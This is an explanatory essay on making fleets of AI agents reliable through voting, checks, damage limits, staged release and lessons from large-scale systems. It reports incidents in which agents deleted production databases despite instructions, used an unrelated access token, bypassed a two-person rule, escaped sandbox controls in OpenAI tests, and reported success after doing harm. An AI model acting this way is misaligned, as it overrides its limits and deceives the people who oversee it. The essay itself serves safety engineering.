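Long before AI agents existed, engineers tried N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification. A computer runs the programs side by side and uses the majority output. The idea came from hardware, where redundant parts work well because parts wear out independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that redundant programs may not work as well, because software fails through design faults rather than wear.

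*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read radar data, evaluated 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing wouldn't remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

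Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed. If failures had been independent, this would have happened on only about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result because computers round numbers. Others checked for only one of the two angles, 0° and 180°, at which three points lie on a straight line. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed involved programs from both universities, so teaching at one university can't explain them.

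Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They blamed casual methods, student programmers and too little testing. They also said that a more disciplined experiment of their own had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson objected that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults without testing whether the programs failed independently, and that different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The UCLA specification had also prescribed much of the design, leaving the programs less room to differ. A NASA study of 20 programs, by a team that included one of the critics, had also found that failures weren't independent.

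Voting greatly reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. On average, one of their programs failed about 700 times in a million inputs, while a vote among three failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once, so a safety calculation that assumed independence would have been wrong by a factor of about 40.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify this assumption of independence for the most critical systems, which need very high reliability. Joint failures are even rarer than single ones, so measuring them would take even longer.

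In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with agents that used 23 models and wrote in Python, Pascal and Rust. Of their 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. At least two of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected. Programs in all three languages contained the same geometry mistake. They used the circle through three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them.

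A vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. More than half of the failures without voting came from one bad program, which two good ones could always outvote. Voting helped much less with a mistake that programs shared, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times per million.

### A million steps without an error

Voting works far better when shared errors are rare. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested a system called MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). A model that made one error in 1,000 moves would make about 1,000 errors.

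MAKER gives each move to a separate agent. The agent sees only the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position, not the rest of the history, which could confuse it. It replies with the next move and the resulting position, which MAKER passes to the next agent.

For each move, MAKER collects votes until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. If each vote is correct with probability *p* and all the wrong votes agree, a lead of *k* votes selects the correct answer with probability

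1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

When *p* is 99.9% and *k* is 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the whole solution has about a 99.9% chance of being correct. A task of a billion moves would need a lead of four votes for the same chance. The total number of votes therefore grows only slightly faster than the length of the task.

Before counting votes, MAKER also discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because both are signs that the agent's reasoning has gone wrong. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones. Long replies were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. The main benefit was that the first two votes on a move were both wrong less often.

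The system made every move correctly. Each move needed at least three votes, or more than three million in total, and nearly all of the cost came from the first three rounds of voting. One move took 18 votes because some agents misread which disk was on top of a peg. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, and estimated that this saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered. Cognizant (2025), the company behind the research, says that small models gave the most reliability per dollar.

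The puzzle suited this method unusually well. With the strategy fixed, every move had exactly one correct answer, so votes were easy to count. The moves were similar in difficulty, and a short description contained everything an agent needed. The researchers also knew the correct answers, so they could measure the error rate before paying for the full run. When they tried the same 10,000 moves twice, no move went wrong both times. They wanted to test whether agents could follow a plan for a million steps, and they acknowledge that an ordinary computer program could have solved the puzzle.

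Meyerson and colleagues also tried a more general version on multiplication, in which agents voted on how to split up the problem as well as on the answers. With enough votes, the agents solved all the test problems with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

Voting has helped less with ordinary programming. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs by 12 models on 224 problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five came from the same model, the vote achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. Failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, such as the largest number a program had to handle.

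*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested 15 models. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. On about 14% of questions, therefore, at least one model gave the correct answer but majority voting did not select it.

### Checking the answer

A good check can pick out the correct answer even when most attempts are wrong, and it can take much less work than repeating the task. Suppose a check takes a tenth as much work as the task and catches 99% of wrong answers. An agent that is wrong 1% of the time, and tries again whenever it fails the check, will give a wrong final answer about 0.01% of the time. This takes about 1.1 times as much work as a single attempt. A majority vote among three attempts takes three times as much work and leaves 0.03% wrong, even if errors are independent. However, retrying doesn't remove errors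 that the check can't detect.

Tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected results. They are easy to repeat but often miss rare failures. A program that fails 700 times in a million, the average in the 1986 experiment, has an 87% chance of passing 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson also suspected that people who write tests make the same mistakes as programmers. This is a particular risk when an agent tests its own work. If its code wrongly counts customers as inactive after a month, it will probably write a test that expects the same result.

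A type system labels each value in a program by kind, such as a date or an amount of money, and rejects programs that mix up the kinds. The check takes almost no time and covers every input, but it can't distinguish two values of the same kind. One student in the 1986 experiment used the wrong point's coordinate in a calculation. Both coordinates were ordinary numbers, so the compiler accepted the program, and the mistake caused 1,297 failures.

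A company can also compare an agent's report with the actual state of the environment. If an agent says it has cancelled a flight, a program can check the airline's system to see whether the booking still exists. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses a similar idea to combine several attempts at a long task. The agent that combines them has instructions to trust what tools returned over what the other agents concluded, so one clear observation can outweigh a conclusion that most of the agents reached.

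### Machine-checked proofs

The strongest check is a proof that a computer verifies step by step. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, checks proofs with a small program called a kernel. The MIT lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) explain that people need to trust the kernel but not whoever wrote the proof. An AI can therefore make thousands of bad attempts without adding to the work of human checkers.

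Checking results by computer has worked very well in mathematics. Lean FRO, which develops the proof checker Lean, reports that in January 2026 people and AI together produced proofs of several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with versions that Lean could check. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, describes in the talk *Lean* how two mathematicians solved another Erdős problem, which carried a $1,000 prize, and had ChatGPT write the Lean proof. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) notes that no researcher can personally verify every result. With a proof checker, verifying more proofs mainly takes more computer time.

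Proofs can also cover software. In another talk, de Moura reported that a general-purpose AI had translated zlib, a data compression library, into Lean and proved the new code correct for every possible input, which no amount of testing could establish.

A proof checker can't check whether the statement proved is the right one. For example, the statement that unpacking a compressed file always returns the original is also true of a program that doesn't compress anything. Someone has to read the statement and its definitions, which is usually much quicker than reading the proof. If the AI that wrote them also does this check, it may repeat any misunderstanding it had when writing them.

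The specification may also be ambiguous. Ron and colleagues found that the 1986 specification allowed two ways of measuring an angle, which gave different answers in borderline cases because of rounding. A programmer could prove a program correct under either reading.

The table applies the three scaling questions to voting and to each kind of check.

| Method | Cost per run | Human time | Errors it misses |
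|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among three | About three times the work | Almost none per run | Those that most of the voters share |
| Tests | Usually small | For each type of task | Untested cases, and misunderstandings shared with the test writer |
| Type system | Almost nothing | To define the types | Wrong values of the right type |
| Proof checker | Cheap to check, but someone has to write the proof | To read each new statement | A wrong or incomplete statement |
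| Comparison with the environment | A few queries | To decide what to compare | Changes in places nobody looks |

### Where repetition and checking stop

Both methods have trouble with tasks that have no agreed correct answer. MAKER counts only identical answers as votes for the same move, but two good replies to an angry customer will almost never be identical. Meyerson and colleagues suggest having a model decide which answers are equivalent, though that model could also make mistakes. Even in programming, Nogueira and colleagues excluded six problems that allowed more than one valid output, because correctness was difficult to assess. A company can check whether a reply offers the right refund, but has to use judgement about the tone.

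Side effects are a more serious problem for safety. If two out of three agents free up disk space by deleting the backups, that method wins the majority vote and passes a test that only measures free space. Comparing all the files before and after would reveal the missing backups, but not an email that an agent sent to the wrong person.

Some actions can't be repeated. Three agents can each draft an email, but only one should send it. The agents therefore have to vote before acting, when they may all be relying on the same misleading web page.

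For irreversible actions, a company can require two agents to agree. Swedish State Railways used this approach for signals around Gothenburg, where two programs ran side by side and the lights turned red if their results differed. This works well for trains because stopping is usually safe.

Asking a second agent about each of the example fleet's roughly 80,000 irreversible actions a day would increase the number of decisions by less than 1%. Suppose all 50 daily harmful actions are among these 80,000 and the second agent makes mistakes as often as the first. If their errors are independent, both agents approve a harmful action only about once a month. They disagree about 100 times a day, which one reviewer can handle, though real agents would also disagree about many harmless choices. If the two agents share a tenth of their errors, they still both approve about five harmful actions a day.

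## Limiting the damage of one failure

Even if two agents must agree on every irreversible action, they will sometimes both approve a harmful one, and no test of practical length can show that this is rare enough in a large fleet. A company can also set damage limits, which cap what one failure can affect, whatever caused it. If a shopping agent pays with a card that allows $500 a day, its owner can't lose more than $500 a day through the card, whether the agent misread a price, believed a fraudulent website or received a faulty update.

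### Why a cap is easier to check than a failure rate

A fleet's expected harm is *N* × *r* × *h*, the number of runs times the failure rate times the average harm per failure. Cutting the average harm tenfold reduces expected harm as much as adding a nine of reliability. At $10,000 each, the example fleet's 50 daily harmful actions cost $500,000 a day. If all of this harm comes from bad purchases, a $500 daily spending cap on each agent reduces it to at most $25,000 a day without lowering the failure rate.

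A cap can also rule out disasters that are too rare to find by testing. Suppose again that one harmful action in 10,000 costs $1 billion, and that the fleet's owner will accept at most one such loss in a century, or 18.25 billion runs. By the rule of three, the owner would need about 55 billion runs, or 300 years of work, without such a loss to show that the fleet meets this standard.

A tester can check the $500 spending cap in an afternoon by trying to spend $501 and seeing whether the payment system refuses. Because the system applies the same simple rule every time, the tester learns far more about it from a few attempts than they would about an agent from a few runs. The result also stays valid when the company switches to a new model.

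The tester has to find every way an agent can spend money. A company can cap how many records an agent reads or how many people it emails, but it can't easily cap the harm one email does.

### Permissions and isolation

Narrow permissions give an agent only the access its task requires. If an agent that answers questions about invoices can read them but not change them, no misunderstanding or hostile web page can make it delete them. When an agent creates other agents to help it, the helpers should generally get only part of its permissions, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026).

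Written instructions are a poor substitute for restricting an agent's access. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", when nobody was supposed to change anything. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent still had permission to make changes, so the freeze depended on it following instructions.

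PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its database in nine seconds in April 2026. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes how the agent ran into a login problem on a test system and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The agent found an access token for managing web domains in an unrelated file and used it to send one command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

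Crane blames Railway for issuing tokens that can do anything. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

Amazon disputes press reports about the agent that caused a 13-hour outage in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the agent had operator-level permissions and nobody had to review its changes. Another account describes a two-person rule that the agent bypassed. Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, which it says could have caused the same problem with any tool. It also says that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that it has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

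Excessive access is dangerous with any tool, as Amazon says. But an engineer with too much access usually knows which systems customers depend on, while an agent may treat deleting such a system as a reasonable step in a repair.

Isolated environments, often called sandboxes, separate an agent's work from everything else. An agent that tests a program on a copy of the company's data can ruin only the copy. This protection fails if the sandbox has an unnoticed connection to something outside it. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that in September 2026, Claude Code deleted about 48,000 real project files in 103 seconds, although it had been told to change only a test copy. It misjudged where the copy ended because of a Windows feature that makes one folder lead to another. A capable agent may also look for a way out, as agents did in OpenAI's hacking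 tests when they got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet.

### Spending and rate limits

A spending cap on each agent limits the loss from one failure, but the total loss can still be large if every agent fails at once. Suppose the example fleet's 10,000 agents buy supplies for customers, and each can spend at most $500 a day. If 50 agents fail independently in a day, they waste at most $25,000. But if a faulty currency converter gives every agent wrong prices, the fleet can waste $5 million in a day without any agent exceeding its cap.

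The owner therefore also needs a cap on the whole fleet, which can be much lower than the sum of the individual caps. One agent may have a good reason to spend $500 in a day, but all 10,000 rarely will. The fleet normally spends $400,000 a day, and if purchases are independent, the standard deviation of this total is $8,000 (one agent's standard deviation of $80, times the square root of 10,000). A fleet cap of $450,000 is more than six standard deviations above normal spending but less than a tenth of the $5 million that the individual caps allow. In practice, the cap has to be looser, because many customers may want the same things before a holiday.

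An hourly cap can limit the loss further. The fleet normally spends about $16,700 an hour. If the cap is $30,000 an hour and staff stop the agents within the hour, the loss is at most $30,000. With only a daily cap, the agents could spend all $450,000 in the first few minutes. Any fleet cap also stops harmless purchases once the fleet reaches it, so a few broken or hijacked agents could use up the allowance for all the others.

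Rate limits do the same for actions that don't cost money. If Claude Code had been able to delete only ten files a minute, it would have deleted about 17 in those 103 seconds instead of 48,000. But a rate limit wouldn't have helped PocketOS, which lost everything to a single command.

Rate limits per agent can also fail to protect a shared service, because thousands of agents can overload it even if each makes a modest number of requests. The service therefore has to limit total requests as well. In July 2026, sustained heavy use by agents made one of OpenAI's shared internal services unavailable.

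### Delays, backups and undo

A delay before an irreversible action gives people time to cancel it. When people deleted data through Railway's website, they had 48 hours to change their minds, but deletions through its programming interface, which the PocketOS agent used, took effect at once. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both.

Besides a delay, Crane wants destructive actions to require a confirmation that an agent can't give, such as a reply to a text message. This would have stopped the agent if the person had read the message carefully, but most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. A delayed deletion hides the data immediately, so customers complain while the company can still restore it. Nobody has to do anything about correct deletions, which makes a delay much better suited to a large fleet.

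A delay doesn't protect data that nobody misses within 48 hours, such as old tax records. It is also impractical for many other irreversible actions, such as making a payment that is due today or answering a customer who needs a reply now.

Backups protect against deletions that people discover later, but only if the agent can't delete them too. PocketOS's regular backups were on the same volume as the database, so the same command removed both. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. When rental customers arrived to collect cars the next morning, the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Euronews (2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. Railway also kept copies elsewhere in case of a disaster, and eventually recovered the data.

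In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He got them back because he stored the files in Dropbox, which keeps old versions that Claude couldn't reach, according to Cross.

For long tasks, Reid and colleagues recommend saving the agents' state at intervals so that a company can return to the last good version and lose only the work done since then. However, restoring that version can't recall an email that an agent has sent or undo the disclosure of a customer's medical history to a stranger.

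### Automatic stops

An automatic stop halts the fleet when reported failures rise above a threshold. The example fleet normally takes about two harmful actions an hour. If failures are independent, chance alone would trigger a stop set at ten in an hour only about once in 21 months.

If the fleet stops after ten reports of harmful actions, the damage this prevents depends mainly on how quickly the reports arrive. Suppose a faulty tool makes every agent take one harmful action in its next run. A run takes about 29 minutes, so the fleet takes nearly 350 harmful actions a minute and reaches ten in two seconds. But if each report takes five minutes to arrive, the agents will have taken more than 1,700 harmful actions before they stop. Lowering the threshold from ten to five would prevent only about five of them.

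The stop must also reach every agent. Reid and colleagues warn that when a company shuts down a supervising agent, the agents it created may keep running. Stopping isn't always safe, because an agent that halts halfway through moving a hospital's records may leave some patients without records.

### Staged release

Staged release limits the damage from a faulty update. The company gives a new version to a small share of its agents first and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong.

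Suppose a new version has a fault that causes a harmful action in one run in 1,000, and the company gives it to 1% of the example fleet. These 100 agents do 5,000 runs on the first day, so the fault causes about five harmful actions, compared with about 500 if the whole fleet had received the new version.

| Share of fleet with the new version | Runs on the first day | Harmful actions from the fault | Harmful actions at the usual rate | Time for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-100,000 fault |
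|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,000 | 5 | 0.5 | 60 days |
| 10% | 50,000 | 50 | 5 | 6 days |
| 100% | 500,000 | 500 | 50 | 14 hours |

The company still has to notice the five harmful actions. Suppose it withdraws the new version if it notices at least three harmful actions by the 100 agents on the first day. If it notices every harmful action, it will withdraw the faulty version about 91% of the time and wrongly withdraw a version without the fault about 1.4% of the time. If it notices only 23% of harmful actions, the share that a simple text search found in the earlier audit of agents' runs, it will withdraw the faulty version about 13% of the time.

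Staged release also gives little protection against rare faults. A fault that occurs in one run in 100,000 would probably go unnoticed for weeks in a release to 1% of the fleet, then cause five harmful actions per day after the full release.

The best-known example of an update without stages is one from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed Windows computers on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released new versions of its software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. But it sent out updates to the software's threat-detection data, including this one, without stages so that it could respond quickly to new attacks.

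CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to a Microsoft estimate quoted in CRN's *Microsoft*. If CrowdStrike had first sent it to 1% of those devices, at most 85,000 would have crashed, and the company would probably have noticed within minutes.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the 19 July outage to a mismatch in the company's software. Data updates could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. The company's tests didn't reveal this because they accepted any value for the 21st, as did the first four updates of this type. The 19 July update was the first to require the software to read the missing value.

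The faulty software had gone through a staged release months earlier without trouble because nothing had yet triggered the fault. The same could happen with a fleet of agents. For example, a staged release in November won't reveal that a model misreads a tax form first used in January. Companies should release new instructions and tool settings in stages, as well as new models.

CrowdStrike now sends each data update to successively larger groups, waits between groups to see the effects, and withdraws the update if there are problems. It also lets customers choose when and where to install these updates. Microsoft (2025) requires its security partners to release updates gradually and monitor the results.

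Microsoft also advises customers to put less valuable machines in the groups that receive updates first. For agents, this makes the first failures less harmful, but it may hide faults that appear only in difficult or important work. Updating in stages also delays fixes for dangerous problems across most of the fleet.

### What limits cost

Narrow permissions make agents less useful. If they block even 1% of the example fleet's runs, agents will ask for wider access 5,000 times a day, enough to occupy 50 people handling 100 requests each. A busy company will be tempted to grant permanent exceptions, and after enough exceptions the permissions are no longer narrow. Abdelwahab admits that "the path of least resistance" at Railway produced a token with more access than the work required. Exceptions that expire are safer. Railway's newer connection for agents uses short-lived tokens that cover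 only the projects a user selects.

Many permitted actions can also add up to harm. If each agent in the example fleet may read 20 customer records a day, the fleet can read 200,000. An attacker who controls enough of the agents could copy a whole customer database without any agent exceeding its limit. Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for harm that arises from many individually reasonable actions, with no decisive step to blame. To prevent such harm, a company has to count the total actions on the database as well as each agent's actions.

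### Limits across many fleets

A company can add up its own agents' actions but not those of other companies. Suppose a thousand companies each cap their fleet's spending at $30,000 an hour, and a false report of a shortage leads all their agents to buy the same medicine. Together they can spend $30 million an hour while every company stays within its cap. Only an organization that can see all the purchases, such as the marketplace or a payment provider, can limit the total.

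Reid and colleagues divide groups of agents into three tiers according to who can limit the damage from one failure. An organisation that runs every agent in a group can impose any limit it likes. When agents from several organisations share a platform, the limits depend on rules those organisations have agreed. The open internet has no central authority, so limits there depend on voluntary standards and shared infrastructure. They identify who could act on each risk but don't recommend policies.

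*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a more ambitious approach in which agents trade with one another in sandboxed markets, separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through approved channels, and people would check outputs such as payments and messages before they took effect. Circuit breakers would interrupt cascading failures, much as stock exchanges halt trading after a sharp fall, and other controls would limit the capabilities a group of agents could acquire.

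Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge a "leakage problem". A market is valuable only if its agents can affect the real world, but every channel that allows this could also let harm out. They also concede that human checks may be too slow for agents to remain competitive. The example fleet alone would send about 80,000 irreversible actions a day to those checks, so the proposal would need automated limits for all but the most serious actions. The proposal is untested, and they recommend starting with prototypes for narrow, controllable uses.

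Limits across companies also require a way to tell who owns each agent. Reid et al. and Tomašev et al. both want each agent to have an identity linked to an accountable owner. Otherwise, an owner whose agents had reached their spending cap could register another thousand under new names and keep buying.

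## How software changes as it grows, and how far the comparison holds

Companies were running thousands of unreliable computers long before they had unreliable agents in similar numbers. Their engineers had to redesign systems as those systems grew, because a cost or failure too small to notice at one size can become the main problem at a hundred times that size.

### Designing for ten times the load

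Jeff Dean, a senior engineer at Google, turned this into a rule of thumb. In the talk *Challenges in Building Large-Scale Information Retrieval Systems* (2009), he advised engineers to design for about tenfold growth but plan a rewrite before growth reaches a hundredfold. These numbers were approximate, and he gave different ones in other talks. He suggested planning for growth of 5 to 50 times in *Building Software Systems at Google and Lessons Learned* (2010), and 10 or 20 times in the undated *Software Engineering Advice from Building Large-Scale Distributed Systems*.

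Between 1999 and 2009, Google's daily searches grew about a thousandfold. Google made seven significant revisions to its search system in that time, so daily searches less than tripled, on average, between revisions.

One of these revisions changed where Google kept its index, the list of pages on which each word appears. In 1999 the index was on disks, divided among many machines, and every search had to read from all the parts. Google added more parts as the web grew, which meant more disk reads per search, and more copies of each part as traffic grew. By early 2001 it had enough machines to hold the whole index in their combined memory, so it moved the index there from disk, which made searches much faster.

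The new design could also fail in new ways. A search now involved thousands of machines instead of dozens, and an unusual search that triggered a bug could crash all of them at once. Dean called such searches "queries of death".

The example fleet's 500,000 runs a day are 25,000 times the developer's 20. By Dean's rule, a company growing that much would have to redesign its safeguards at least twice. It can find out on paper when a design will stop working. Google's *Introducing Non-Abstract Large System Design* recommends increasing one requirement dramatically, then asking whether the design is still feasible, whether it fails gracefully and whether a better one exists. Human review of every run isn't feasible for the example fleet, since it would need 5,000 reviewers.

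### Treating failure as normal

*The Google File System* (Ghemawat, Gobioff and Leung, 2003) describes how Google stored its data on cheap machines, over 1,000 of them in the largest installations. At that size some machines are always broken, so the designers treated component failures as "the norm rather than the exception".

The system divides files into chunks of up to 64 megabytes and normally keeps three copies of each on different machines. A central machine, the master, records where the copies are and exchanges regular messages with the storage machines. If a storage machine stops responding, the master has others make new copies of the chunks it held.

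Ghemawat and colleagues tested this by causing failures on purpose, a method called fault injection. They shut down one machine that held 600 gigabytes, and the system restored all the missing copies in 23.2 minutes. When they shut down two machines, 266 chunks had only one copy left. The system gave these priority, and each had a second copy again within two minutes. Google's staff also routinely shut servers down by killing the program, so the recovery procedure ran regularly.

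Fast repair protects data even if the machines don't improve. Suppose each machine fails once a year on average, independently of the others. After one copy of a chunk is lost, the chance of losing both remaining copies before the repair finishes is about one in 130,000 if the repair takes a day, and about one in 500 million if it takes 23.2 minutes.

Real machines often fail together. Dean's list of typical problems in a new cluster's first year includes about 1,000 individual machine failures and about 20 rack failures, each of which takes out 40 to 80 machines at once. Rack failures therefore interrupt 800 to 1,600 machines in that year, about as many as individual failures do. For this reason, Google's file system puts the copies of each chunk of a file on different racks.

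The single master became a problem as the system grew. *GFS* (McKusick and Quinlan, 2009), an interview with a former technical leader of the project, describes growth from hundreds of terabytes to tens of petabytes, about a hundredfold. The master needed up to 64 bytes of memory for each chunk, which comes to 100 megabytes for 100 terabytes of files and 10 gigabytes for 10 petabytes. Small files made this worse, because a one-megabyte file used as much of the master's memory as a 64-megabyte one. Thousands of programs also had to wait for the same machine.

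Google divided its storage into separate cells, each with its own master, so a master's failure affected only one cell. It also automated the replacement of failed masters. At first, people did this by hand and a cell could be down for an hour, but by 2009 it took tens of seconds. The old design survived hundredfold growth, but only with a lot of tuning and changes to the programs that used it. By then, Google was building a replacement with hundreds of masters.

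### Waiting for the slowest server

A server doesn't have to break to cause trouble. *The Tail at Scale* (2013), an article about Google's methods, gives the example of a server that usually answers in 10 milliseconds but takes a second or more for one request in 100. If a search needs only this server, 1% of users have to wait. If it needs answers from 100 such servers, a user waits whenever any of them is slow, which happens with probability

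1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰

or 63%. Better servers only postpone the problem. If just one request in 10,000 is slow but a search needs 2,000 servers, 18% of users still have to wait.

Google concluded that it couldn't remove every cause of delay, so it designed its systems to tolerate slow servers. If a server hasn't answered after a short time, the system sends the request to another server with the same data and uses whichever answer comes first. In a test that read 1,000 values from 100 servers, this method cut the time within which 99.9% of attempts finished from 1,800 to 74 milliseconds and increased the number of requests by 2%. Some search systems also occasionally return results without waiting for the last few servers.

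Google sometimes takes a slow server out of service and keeps sending it copies of real requests until its speed recovers. A company could do something similar with a group of agents whose failure rate has risen, giving them copies of real tasks in an isolated environment until they are safe to use again. This would take much longer because harmful actions are rare, whereas a slow server can be detected within seconds.

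### Training on thousands of GPUs

Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculations in AI. The GPUs worked in step, so one failure could force the whole job to restart. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. About 78% were due to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. At the same rate per GPU, someone with a single GPU would wait almost six years for an interruption.

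Meta still kept the job training more than 90% of the time because it recovered quickly. If recovery takes *t* minutes, the job is making progress at a given moment only if nothing has failed in the last *t* minutes. When failures are independent and happen every *m* minutes on average, the share of time spent training is therefore

e^(−*t*/*m*)

The table applies Llama 3's failure rate per GPU to jobs of different sizes.

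| GPUs | Average time between failures | Time spent training if recovery takes 10 minutes | If recovery takes 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 years | Practically 100% | Practically 100% |
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 95% | 98% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 72% | 91% |
| 600,000 | 5 minutes | 14% | 55% |

Ten minutes of recovery hardly matters with 16,384 GPUs, but with 600,000 it takes up most of the job's time.

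Meta's training job on about 100,000 GPUs did worse than the table predicts. According to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), recovery took 10 minutes and the job was training only 44% of the time. By the formula, that implies a failure about every 12 minutes instead of every 30. Meta and its partners then changed the design so that only the group of GPUs containing the failure restarts while the other groups keep training. This cut recovery to 3 minutes and raised training time to 80%, close to the 78% that the formula gives.

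For even larger jobs, recovery alone may not be enough. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving several groups of GPUs the same pieces of training data, so that the job can continue if one group fails. In simulations with up to 600,000 GPUs, this reduced training time by 40% to 50% compared with ordinary replication, though it needs two to three times as much computation as training without spare copies.

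A failure rate measured on one cluster can be a poor predictor of the rate on another. *TrainMover* (2024) cites figures from Meta of one failure every 7.9 hours for a job with 1,024 GPUs and one every 2.7 hours for Llama 3. The Llama 3 job had 16 times as many GPUs but failed only about three times as often. Agents do much more varied work than GPUs, so their failure rates may differ even more from one company to the next.

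### Error budgets

Site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running, uses error budgets to decide how much failure to allow. A team sets a target, for example that 99.9% of requests should succeed. The other 0.1% is the error budget, so a service with 10 million requests a month can fail 10,000 of them. While any of the budget is left, developers can release new features. Once it runs out, they stop and work on reliability until the service meets its target again.

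A company could manage its failure budget for agents in the same way. Suppose the example fleet's owner accepts 1,500 minor harmful actions in 30 days, the fleet's usual number. After ten days, a new version doubles the rate to 100 a day. The fleet used 500 of its budget in the first ten days and will use the other 1,000 in the next ten, so the owner has to act by day 20.

Stopping new releases isn't enough in this case, because the agents would keep taking 100 harmful actions a day. The owner also has to go back to the old version, narrow the agents' permissions or give them fewer tasks.

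The owner also has to be able to count the failures. A web server can record most of its own errors, but an agent that has done harm may report success. If the owner detects only 23% of harmful actions, the share that a simple text search found in the earlier audit, a month with 1,500 of them will appear to have 345, and the budget will seem almost unused.

For severe harm, the budget may be one action a year or less, so the first failure uses it all up without warning. It therefore helps to count the attempts that a monitor blocks as well as those that get through. If the monitor stops 95% of severe harmful actions, there are 20 attempts for every one that gets through, so the owner can detect a rise in attempts in about a twentieth of the time it would take by counting only the failures. The count still misses any kind of harm that the monitor can't detect.

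### Failures that don't stop the machine

The arithmetic of large systems applies to agents with little change. A company can replace a crashed agent as easily as Google replaces a server, and it can divide a fleet into cells with separate tools and data so that one fault doesn't affect everyone. But restarting an agent doesn't bring back the files it deleted, whereas restarting a training job undoes almost all the effects of a broken GPU.

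Agent failures are also much harder to notice. Google's file system detects broken machines because they stop responding, but an agent that has deleted the wrong database still responds normally and starts its next task.

Software engineers have dealt with part of this problem. In the late 1990s, many of Google's machines could not detect errors in their own memory. Dean recalls that when engineers sorted a terabyte of data, it came out "mostly sorted", and when they sorted it again, it came out mostly sorted in a different way. Google started storing each record with a checksum, a short number calculated from the data and used to detect changes to it. In Google's file system, every 64-kilobyte block has a 32-bit checksum. If a block changes at random, the chance that its checksum still matches is about one in four billion. By comparison, Claude Code's monitor missed between 6% and 54% of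 the actions it should have blocked, depending on the test.

A checksum can't catch a processor's mistake in the original calculation, because the system computes the checksum from the wrong result. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of GPU faults, reports that Meta attributed six of the interruptions to Llama 3's training to silent data corruption, in which hardware produces wrong data without an error message. Google estimated that such corruption occurred every week or two while it was training its Gemini models. Demanding AI calculations can expose defects in chips that passed factory tests.

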